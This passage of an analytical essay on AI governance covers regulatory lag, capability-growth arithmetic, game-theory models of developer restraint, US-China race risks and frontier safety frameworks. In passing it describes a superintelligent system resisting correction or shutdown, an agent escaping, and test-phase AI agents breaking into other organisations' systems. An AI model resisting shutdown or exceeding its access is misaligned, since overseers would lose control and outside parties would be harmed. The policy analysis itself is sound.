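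Ogburn listed several reasons for such delays. Somebody had to invent the new rule, and legislatures that met every two years were slow to copy it. The people harmed were often not the people who would pay for the remedy. Some people also defended old customs for their own sake.

According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, the cultural lag hypothesis was popular from the 1920s through the 1950s even though critics had attacked it as subjective. The critics had a point. Ogburn dated American forest conservation from about 1904 and put the lag at a quarter of a century or more, but that estimate depends on his own judgement that a large conservation effort should have started around 1875. Calling an AI rule two years late requires the same kind of judgement about when the rule should have been in place.

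David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in 1980. People can easily change a young technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In one of his examples, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, whole cities depended on driving.

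Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that he saw competition as an obstacle to this because rivals tend to perfect one approach and stop exploring others. This fairly describes frontier AI developers, most of whom build on large language models.

Later experience suggests that the dilemma is real but much harder in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, separates knowledge of a risk from the ability to control it. Biologists in 1974 knew little about the dangers of recombinant DNA, but control was strong because public agencies funded the research and the scientists formed a small, close network. Nuclear engineers also could not reliably calculate the risk of a rare accident, so they built several layers of protection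 into a small number of plants. The article places AI among the harder cases because the term covers many different activities, and a rule aimed at all of them can easily miss the dangerous ones.

Frontier development is narrower than AI as a whole, and only a few organisations do it, so it is easier to control than the article's general conclusion implies. But frontier developers rely mainly on private money, so no funding agency has the power over them that the National Institutes of Health had over biologists.

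The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under none. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives an example. Congress tied its clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard from time to time. Once the agency did so, enforcing the requirements as written would have been absurd.

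Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. But if AI capabilities stopped growing tomorrow, the two problems would move in opposite directions for a while. Lawmakers would have a fixed target, so Marchant's gap would start to close, and after some years Ogburn's lag would too. Collingridge's difficulty would at first get worse, because hospitals, armies and software companies would keep building their work around the existing systems. Slower progress helps with this difficulty only if people use the extra time to find the technology's harms before they come to depend on it.

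### Growth during a two-year wait

If a quantity has a doubling time of d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

The American guidelines of June 1976 came 23 months after the biologists' moratorium letter of July 1974. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated, it would double 3.3 times in 23 months, growing about 10-fold. At the more recent estimates of around four months, it would double 5.75 times, growing about 54-fold. At the 3.6 months that Faisal reported, it would grow 84-fold. Because the doubling time is in the exponent, changing the estimate by a few weeks changes the result a lot.

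| Interval | Length | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA letter to Asilomar meeting | 7 months | 2-fold | 3.4-fold |
| DNA letter to US guidelines | 23 months | 10-fold | 54-fold |
| Fallout scandal to test ban treaty | 9 years | 44,000-fold | 134 million-fold |
| First ozone warning to Montreal Protocol | 13 years | 5 million-fold | 550 billion-fold |

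The last two rows are illustrations, not forecasts. After thirteen years of doubling every four months, a system that can do a week's work today would be able to do tasks that take a person about ten billion years. Either the growth would stop long before then or the measure would lose its meaning. The 23-month figures are also illustrations, since the trend could slow if money, chips or new ideas run short, or speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

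The formula also works in reverse. For a k-fold increase, the time available is

T = d × log₂(k)

A working year of about 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour working week. The horizon would grow that much in about 23 months if it doubled every four months, and in about 40 months if it doubled every seven. If developers began writing a rule now and were as quick as the biologists, then on the recent trend AI systems would go from week-long to year-long tasks, of the tidy kind METR sets, before the rule was ready.

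The biologists also had the advantage of a moratorium, which this comparison leaves out. Because of it, the danger they were discussing hardly grew in the first seven months. If AI developers stopped all growth for seven of the 23 months, a four-month doubling time would produce 16-fold growth over the other 16, compared with 54-fold without a pause. Progress might be faster after the pause, though, if researchers had saved up ideas to try.

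### Longer tasks and greater danger

The danger from an AI system doesn't rise in proportion to its time horizon. Suppose a cyberattack would take a skilled person 40 hours, and an AI system has a 50% time horizon of two hours. On METR's logistic curve, with a β of 1, the system succeeds in about 5% of its attempts. After the horizon grows 54-fold, it succeeds in 73%, and after another 54-fold growth, in 99%, so the first increase adds much more to the risk from this attack than the second.

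A low success rate can also be dangerous if failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. Even with the original system, an attacker who can make twenty independent attempts without getting caught has a 62% chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders can reduce the risk by using similar systems to find and repair weaknesses first. The danger may therefore rise earlier or later than the horizon suggests, and it may rise in steps.

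The kind of progress a norm has to outpace depends on the norm's purpose. A rule that limits the training of more powerful systems has to keep up with raw capability, which the doubling times describe. A duty to test models and add safeguards has to keep up with dangerous capabilities, such as real help in making a weapon. The deadline for that duty is when a model first crosses the threshold for such a capability, and a developer can miss it if the tests are poor. Conditional commitments, which take effect at such a threshold rather than on a fixed date, rely on somebody noticing that a model has crossed it.

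Norms about particular uses of AI, such as in hospitals or courts, have to keep up with how much AI systems are used in practice, which can grow much more slowly than their capabilities. Norms that restrict who may have a dangerous system must stay ahead of its spread to people who never accepted the norm, and developers can speed up that spread overnight by publishing a model.

### How long a capability stays with a few developers

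Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run the model on their own computers, and train it further. Further training often lets users remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. A norm among a few leading companies can therefore contain a capability for at most roughly as long as it takes open-weight models to match the best closed ones.

In October 2025, Epoch AI used its capabilities index to estimate that this lag averaged around three months. A year earlier, it had estimated a lag of about a year, based on benchmark scores and the computing power used in training. The methods differ, so the gap may not have shrunk by three quarters, and neither estimate covers the models of 2026. Still, three months to a year is a plausible range.

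With a three-month lag, a capability that a closed model had when the developers began a 23-month negotiation would have been available for download for about twenty months by the end. With a one-year lag, it would have been available for eleven. In both cases, a norm that only the leading closed developers accepted would come too late to contain that capability, but it could still apply to the stronger models they had built in the meantime.

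The real lag may be somewhat longer. Developers of open-weight models can tune them to well-known benchmarks, which makes them look closer to the frontier than they are. Leading companies use new models internally before releasing them, but the lag is normally measured from release. The largest models also need expensive hardware, though a state or a criminal group with money can rent or buy it. The lag in a particular dangerous skill can differ from the lag in general ability, and may be longer if developers remove the relevant material from the training data.

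Autonomous weapons show why the time before a technology spreads is valuable. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, reports that eight years of United Nations talks on them had produced almost no common ground by December 2021, and that governments barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion. Trager argues that it is much easier to keep a capability from spreading than to destroy it once many actors have it. Software is easy to copy, but building the hardware for large swarms of armed drones may take the resources of a state. By the same logic, rules on AI are easier to enforce on the chips and data centres needed for training than on a model that is already public.

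### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society has much more time than the growth in capabilities implies. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, their adoption by people and firms, and their diffusion through society. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades even if methods improve very quickly.

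Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from them only after rearranging their buildings around production lines and changing how they hired, trained and organised workers. Each industry had to learn how to do this by experiment.

Safety concerns slow diffusion further. Of about fifty uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Newer models are harder to check. A tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics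 for sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not safely learn from large numbers of crashes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also question the figures on rapid adoption, because free access to a product doesn't quickly change people's habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

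The most important claim for norms is that the benefits and risks of AI both come mainly from deployment. If this is right, the speed of norm-making should be compared with the pace of deployment rather than the doubling time of the time horizon. Regulators could watch how hospitals, banks and airlines use AI and write rules for each sector as problems appear, much as they added circuit breakers to stock markets after automated trading was thought to have contributed to a crash in 2010. A two-year wait would then be short compared with the decades a technology takes to spread.

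A few actors can still adopt AI quickly when average adoption is slow. A hospital must retrain its staff before AI improves its care, but an attacker needs only one working copy and can tolerate many failures. The essay accepts that an AI agent escaping from an obscure user might cause a catastrophe, but treats this separately as a problem of misalignment. It also leaves out military AI, so it doesn't address governments' fear that a rival's armed forces will adopt new systems quickly.

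### Diffusion in 2026

The gap Naam found between benchmark results and real work at Google and OpenAI fits the essay's distinction between methods and applications. A company that can't trust an agent with half an hour of ordinary work has good reason to adopt it cautiously. This supports the view that rules on everyday use have more time to develop than the headline trend suggests, though Naam's figures come from technology companies and are little evidence about hospitals or banks.

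AI research is a harder case for the essay's argument, because developers can use their own models without waiting for a product launch or persuading another organisation to change its routines. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks within seven months. METR reportedly traced most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to the use of AI in research, though some economists attribute more of it to higher spending.

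Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation's role in AI development to grow gradually, without a single moment at which AI begins to improve itself. The 2026 figures are consistent with that, but a gradual change that takes months is still very fast for a legislature. If AI speeds up research while courts and regulators keep working at their old speed, the gap Marchant described will widen even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly.

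The break-in at Hugging Face is more direct evidence against tying risk to deployment, because the agents that harmed an outside company were still in testing and served no customers. A defender of the essay could reasonably reply that giving an agent access to real networks is a kind of deployment, whatever the company calls it. But then safety rules would have to be in place when a developer first connects a capable agent to tools it could misuse, which may be months before the public can use the system. One incident with limited damage can't show how common or severe such harms will become, but it does show that a norm that takes effect only at release can be too late, even when AI spreads slowly through the wider economy.

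## Why would a competitor keep a norm that could cost it the lead?

A norm that takes effect before release, when a developer first gives a capable agent real tools, slows the developer down, and a less careful rival can use that time. Even a developer that cares only about its own success might keep such a norm if it expected its rivals to do the same, but to stop if it broke the norm. How strongly that expectation motivates the developer depends on how large the prize is, how bad an open race would be, and how soon the race might end.

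### Restraint as a repeated game

Game theorists study this choice with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers decide in every round whether to keep a norm, such as a limit on training until certain safeguards exist. If both keep it, each gets R. If both break it, each gets P. If only one breaks it, that developer gets T and the other gets S. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S, so in a single round each developer does better by breaking the norm, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both kept it than if both broke it.

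Repetition gives them a reason to hold back. Suppose each developer keeps the norm until the other breaks it, and from then on always races. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. Lasting restraint is then worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A developer that breaks the norm gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

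T + δP / (1 − δ)

Restraint pays at least as well as a breach if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The fraction's numerator is what a competitor gains immediately by breaking the norm. The denominator is that gain plus what it loses in each later round.

| Situation | T | R | P | Minimum weight on the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
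| Modest prize | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Large prize | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Large prize, disastrous race | 20 | 3 | −20 | 0.425 |

Rising AI capability can weaken or strengthen the norm, depending on whether developers' belief in the danger keeps up with the value of winning. If only the prize for getting ahead grows, a developer needs much more patience to keep the norm, and one with a weight of 0.7 would keep it at the original prize but break it at the larger one. If the same growth in capability also convinces developers that an open race would end in disaster, the norm can become easier to keep than it was at the start. With R at 3, the minimum weight stays at 0.5 only if P falls by one point for every point that T rises, so a T of 20 would require a P of −14.

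Both developers have to believe a race would be disastrous for the norm to hold. Suppose each has a weight of 0.7, but only one believes this. The other would need a weight of 0.89 to keep the norm, so it breaks the norm even though the first developer fears a race.

Fear can even make a developer easier to exploit. The threat to race after a breach works only if the developer that kept the norm would carry it out, so S would have to be lower than −20 in the third situation. If that developer prefers second place to a disaster, its rival can break the norm and expect it not to race. Game theorists call this situation chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

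### When there may be no next round

The promise of future cooperation is worth less if the race might soon be over. Suppose that after each round there is a chance q that one developer gains a lead nobody can close, and that neither has anything further to gain or lose after that. The next round then counts only if it takes place, and the condition becomes

δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

A developer with a weight of 0.95 would keep the norm in all three situations if the race could not end. With the modest prize, it would keep the norm until q reached about 47%. With the large prize and no fear of disaster, a 6% chance per round would be enough to make it break the norm. If it also thought a race would be disastrous, it would keep the norm until q reached about 55%.

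These figures favor restraint because they assume that breaking the norm doesn't improve a developer's chance of gaining the final lead. If it does, the temptation to break the norm is greater. The worst case is when both developers know which round will be the last. Both will race in that round, since no later cooperation is at stake. They then have no cooperation to protect in the round before, so they will race in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

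A developer that expects superintelligence next year, and expects the first to build it to win permanently, has little reason to keep a norm for the sake of future cooperation. But in *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mainly at Google DeepMind, suggest that AI may bring a series of transformative changes instead of one. They also estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so that a task costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. At that rate, rivals could soon afford to match today's leading capability, which limits the value of any one lead. However, they also discuss recursive improvement, which could let a leader pull further ahead, and leave open how strongly practical bottlenecks would slow it, so developers can't be sure whether a lead would last.

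### How much risk would rivals accept?

In *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter written in 2022, Dafoe uses a war of attrition, a game related to chicken, to estimate how much risk great powers might accept. Two players keep raising the risk until one concedes. Under standard assumptions, each player's expected bid is a third of the prize's expected value. Dafoe reasons that a leader who thinks winning an AI race is worth as much as avoiding nuclear war should be willing to accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. A third is the average bid, so some players could accept more risk.

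He expects real leaders to do worse. They may be overconfident or feel that national honour is at stake, and they will be playing for the first time. When every bidder has to pay, even the losers, an auction for $10 can raise much more than $10, because some bidders realise too late that they should have stayed out.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that trade safety for speed in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, skill matters much more to winning than cutting corners does.

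A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. The calculation is shortest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The same cut adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

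se / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also solve the cases in which teams know only their own capability and in which they know everyone's. For μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
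| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take safety risks, and a weak team seldom wins against several others. For example, with μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

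Less intuitively, knowing rivals' capabilities can make the race riskier. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race. When everyone's capability is known, the top team can see how close the runner-up is, and its safety level is its lead divided by e. A team with a large lead can therefore be careful, while one that is barely ahead takes nearly every risk. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013) placed real AI researchers close to the case where teams don't know their own standing, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers in 2026 can compare released models on public benchmarks, so they are closer to the riskier case where capabilities are known, although unreleased models still leave some doubt.

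Nobody has measured e or μ for real developers, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model also covers only one race, and each team chooses its safety level once, so nobody can reward restraint or punish a breach.

Armstrong and colleagues set aside the case where e is above 1, in which a team prefers a disaster to a rival's success. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take that possibility seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. Evidence that racing is dangerous may not sway an official who is more concerned about falling behind.

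### What rivals need to see

In the repeated game above, a breach comes to light after one round. If it takes k rounds, the breaker collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

A four-round delay in detection raises the minimum weight a party must put on the future to keep the norm. The minimum rises from 0.5 to 0.84 with the modest prize, and from 0.89 to 0.97 with the large prize and no fear of disaster. Slow detection can therefore undo a norm that every party would otherwise keep. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme benefited from such a delay for about twenty years.

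False alarms can also end cooperation. If each round carries a 5% chance that somebody mistakes honest conduct for cheating, cooperation has only a 60% chance of lasting ten rounds, even if nobody cheats. Developers could reduce this risk by racing for only a few rounds after a suspected breach and then returning to the norm, but shorter punishments deter less. With the modest prize, a two-round punishment deters cheating only if the weight on the future is at least 0.62. With the large prize and no fear of disaster, it would take nine rounds of punishment to deter even a perfectly patient developer.

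Dafoe adds that every developer may wrongly see its rivals as reckless, because people disagree about which AI practices are safe and each organisation has reasons to think well of its own. This bias can set off the self-confirming suspicion that Wendt describes. A clear rule that outsiders can check would help more than a general promise to be careful.

But a rival that can check compliance may also learn things that help it compete. Dafoe calls this the transparency-security trade-off and considers it a core obstacle to mutual restraint. An inspection detailed enough to show that a developer has stopped a training run could reveal how it trains its models. A state would also worry that an inspector's map of its data centres might help an enemy attack them.

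Cooperation in a repeated game depends on information about conduct. This seems to conflict with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which more information usually increases the danger, but the information in that model is about capability. An auditor could in principle confirm that a developer ran the required tests without publishing how strong the model is. The two kinds of information can never be fully separated, though. If a rule requires extra safeguards once a model can help design weapons, rivals who learn that a developer has added them can infer what the model can do. *Racing to the Precipice* also notes that secrecy can get in the way of trust and agreement. For norms among developers, it is probably better to disclose conduct and accept some leakage about capability than to keep both hidden. I am less confident of this in a very close race near a single finish, where the leakage could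 do the most harm.

### Does competition weed out the cautious?

If a few developers keep a norm out of conviction, they may lose customers and investors to less scrupulous rivals until only the rivals are left. In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe deal with a version of this problem for states, examining how competitive pressure and technology affect their internal structure.

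According to the general selection argument, states and companies differ in how much strength they will give up for other things they value. Those that give up less become stronger, and over time they conquer or outsell the others, or the others copy them to survive. Restraint therefore becomes rare, even if most people would have preferred it.

The argument has some historical support. *Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) explains why sovereign territorial states prevailed over other forms of political organisation in Europe. The rulers of these states standardised things like weights and measures, and this economic order went along with a greater capacity to wage war. Loose empires and leagues of trading towns lacked that advantage.

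Dafoe uses "value erosion" for the wider danger that competition makes people sacrifice privacy, equality or anything else that conflicts with performance. He answers the objection that life has improved through centuries of such competition. After the industrial revolution, states needed educated and productive workers, so treating people well also made states strong. If AI replaces most human labour, competition could stop favouring what people value.

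However, selection works only if the losers disappear, and modern states hardly ever disappear by conquest. South Vietnam did in 1975, but when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, other states drove it out within seven months. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent, so the system doesn't remove every state that restrains itself. The norm against conquest and support from powerful states protect countries that could never win a war on their own.

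A defender of the selection argument can answer that fear of elimination makes states copy their stronger rivals, without any of them having to be eliminated. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and within a few decades the country had rebuilt its army, industry and government on Western lines to avoid the fate of its colonised neighbours. This answer is convincing for military technology. It also makes the theory less deterministic, since governments acting on fear can be wrong about what they need to copy, and can make agreements that give them less to fear.

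Companies are easier to eliminate than states, so the argument should fit developers better, but eliminating them still takes time. If two developers start at the same size and the careless one grows by 50% a year while the careful one grows by 40%, the careless one will be about twice as large after ten years. That is slow compared with changes in AI, and a large company with profits from other products can absorb the cost of caution for years. Investors could speed up the process, though, by refusing the careful company its next round of funding.

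Competition does not always favour cutting corners, either. Dafoe cites Boeing's 737 MAX and Uber's attempt to catch up in self-driving cars as commercial races that seem to have led companies to take excessive risks. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and aviation authorities grounded the aircraft for well over a year. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the company sold its self-driving business less than three years later. Recklessness hurt both companies commercially, but only after people had died, and because investigators could trace the harm to its source. Competition does not discourage recklessness in this way when the harm is hard to trace, falls mainly on outsiders or is too large for anyone to learn from afterwards.

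### Three risks of a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would be dangerous even for the side that expects to win. The most obvious reason it gives is that at most one side can win, and it may not be the United States.

War is the second risk. A race would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state falling behind might let machines decide on a nuclear launch. Because AI capabilities are hard to observe, both sides might go to war expecting to win. A government that saw its rival approaching superintelligence might also attack before it was too late. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this last possibility. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack on a nuclear-armed country's data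 centres would be extraordinarily reckless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims.

The third risk, loss of control, has no close parallel in earlier arms races. A superintelligent system might pursue goals its developers never intended and resist being corrected or shut down. In their view, racing makes this more likely because it leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate. The least cautious actor may then decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

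Loss of control changes the payoffs of the repeated game because it harms the winner too. Suppose a developer expects to gain 20 from breaking the norm first if things go well, but sees a 30% chance of a disaster worth −20. The expected value of breaking first is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8. With R at 3 and P at 1, the minimum weight on the future needed to sustain the norm falls from 0.89 to 0.71. The developer can reach this conclusion without caring about its rival, but it has to believe the 30% figure, about which experts disagree widely.

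The same self-interest can support a norm of sharing safety methods. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so a state that learns how to prevent this has good reason to tell its rival. Rendall and colleagues mention that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. States may be more reluctant to share AI safety methods, because a technique that makes a rival's system follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful.

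### Is China racing to superintelligence?

If China is already racing, American restraint achieves less, because there is no Chinese restraint to preserve. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that the two countries are racing. They see less secrecy and weaker control of technology than in the nuclear arms race, and find that China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes that regulation helps China.

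American conduct is mixed as well. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Yet his administration has loosened export controls several times and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under some conditions, which a government determined to win at any cost would be unlikely to do.

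This evidence counts against the confident claim that a race is under way, but it can't rule out a secret effort. A country short of advanced chips would also look much like a country that had chosen not to race. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence, and Chinese companies may aim for it whatever their government intends.

The uncertainty is dangerous because if the United States races against a China that is not racing, it could compel Beijing to start. Rendall and colleagues see this as a reason for the United States to avoid provoking a race it may still be able to prevent. An American official could object that the opposite mistake would also be dangerous, because a country that wrongly assumed its rival was showing restraint might not discover the error until it had fallen behind.

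### The case for racing

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing. He expected superintelligence to give its owner overwhelming power and feared that an authoritarian government would use it to make its rule permanent. He therefore wanted the United States to build a healthy lead over China and give up part of it to work on safety during the most dangerous period, since a country that was only just ahead could not safely slow down. The lead would also let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

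*Racing to the Precipice* gives this argument some formal support, because in its model a leader with a larger margin chooses more safety when capabilities are known. A careful country might reason that if its rival will race regardless, holding back only gives the lead to someone less careful. Speed could also shorten a dangerous transition. The Perry World House collection is divided on whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself, and anyone who fears that period more has a reason to want it over quickly.

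The model provides limited support because its teams receive their capabilities by chance. Real countries have to work for a lead, and their rivals respond. If both spend more and neither pulls ahead, they reach the dangerous period sooner, with the same narrow gap between them.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home. The plan also depends on the government caring enough about safety to slow down, but the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI and, in their judgement, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence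 would be safe.

That last assumption seems to me the weakest part of the plan. The leader would have to use its lead to slow down just when winning looked most valuable and nobody could be sure how far behind the rival was. It would be most tempted to break a norm then, and nobody else would be in a position to punish it. A promise to slow down at that point would be more credible if the leader had fixed the conditions in advance and given somebody else the power to enforce them.

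## How mature are the norms that AI developers share?

In 2023, frontier developers began to set conditions under which they would hold back models, but they gave almost no one else the power to enforce those conditions. Until 2026, developers gave up little by keeping these promises. That year, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, and AI agents at two companies broke into other organisations' systems, so there is now some evidence of what developers do when restraint means giving something up.

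### From the White House to Seoul

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first major set of shared promises. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, none of which required a company to stop building anything. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to search their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their models' weights (trained parameters) from theft and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' limitations, study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

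METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the promise to stop to a concept that METR itself introduced in 2023. Under this concept, a developer decides in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards, and what it will do if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), these three policies inspired the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds.

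An advocate proposed a norm, one company tried it, and most of the industry's leading firms had endorsed it within eight months, a sequence that fits Finnemore and Sikkink's account of how norms spread. The firms took longer to act on their endorsement. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories at the time, including all three Chinese ones, had not published the safety framework they promised. That count may be slightly too high, because METR mentions that IBM and Samsung published similar documents, which it left out of its own comparison.

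### What the frameworks have in common

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach. METR compared the same twelve companies' frameworks in March and December 2025. The table shows how many frameworks included each element.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Provision for updating the framework | 12 | 12 |
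| Safeguards on released models | 11 | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |
| Protection of the weights against theft | 11 | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Set times for testing | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |

In both March and December, the only element that all twelve frameworks shared was a provision for changing them. In December, eleven covered chemical or biological weapons and ten covered cyberattacks, but only six covered AI that automates AI research. Between March and December, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked dangers, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation.

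Two frameworks may name the same danger but measure it differently. OpenAI asks whether a model would help a novice make a known biological weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same help, a new model still counts as dangerous under OpenAI's comparison, but may not under Meta's. Two developers could therefore follow their frameworks honestly and reach opposite decisions about identical models.

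METR's table records whether an element is present, but not how much it commits a company to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the organisation SaferAI tried to measure that commitment by scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Safeguards against losing control of an AI system had a median score of 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

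Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are to be expected when the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. Their comparison within the AI industry is harder to dismiss, because a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where companies could copy risk committees and internal auditors from banking without waiting for new science.

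The two studies give different impressions of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. During 2025, xAI added conditions for stopping a release, so METR's count went up. But in its August revision, xAI also changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped its promise that outsiders would test its safeguards. Counting shared elements can therefore make a norm look stronger while companies weaken their wording.

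### Do developers keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each. Two researchers scored every case independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved their disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, scored lowest, at 13%.

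Every company published what its models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score was about 17%. This pattern resembles Wendt's second degree of internalisation, in which actors follow a norm because it serves their interests.

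The scores measure disclosure rather than conduct, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't say so publicly would have scored zero. The researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The study can't show whether membership spreads good habits or whether companies with more staff and more to lose are more likely to join.

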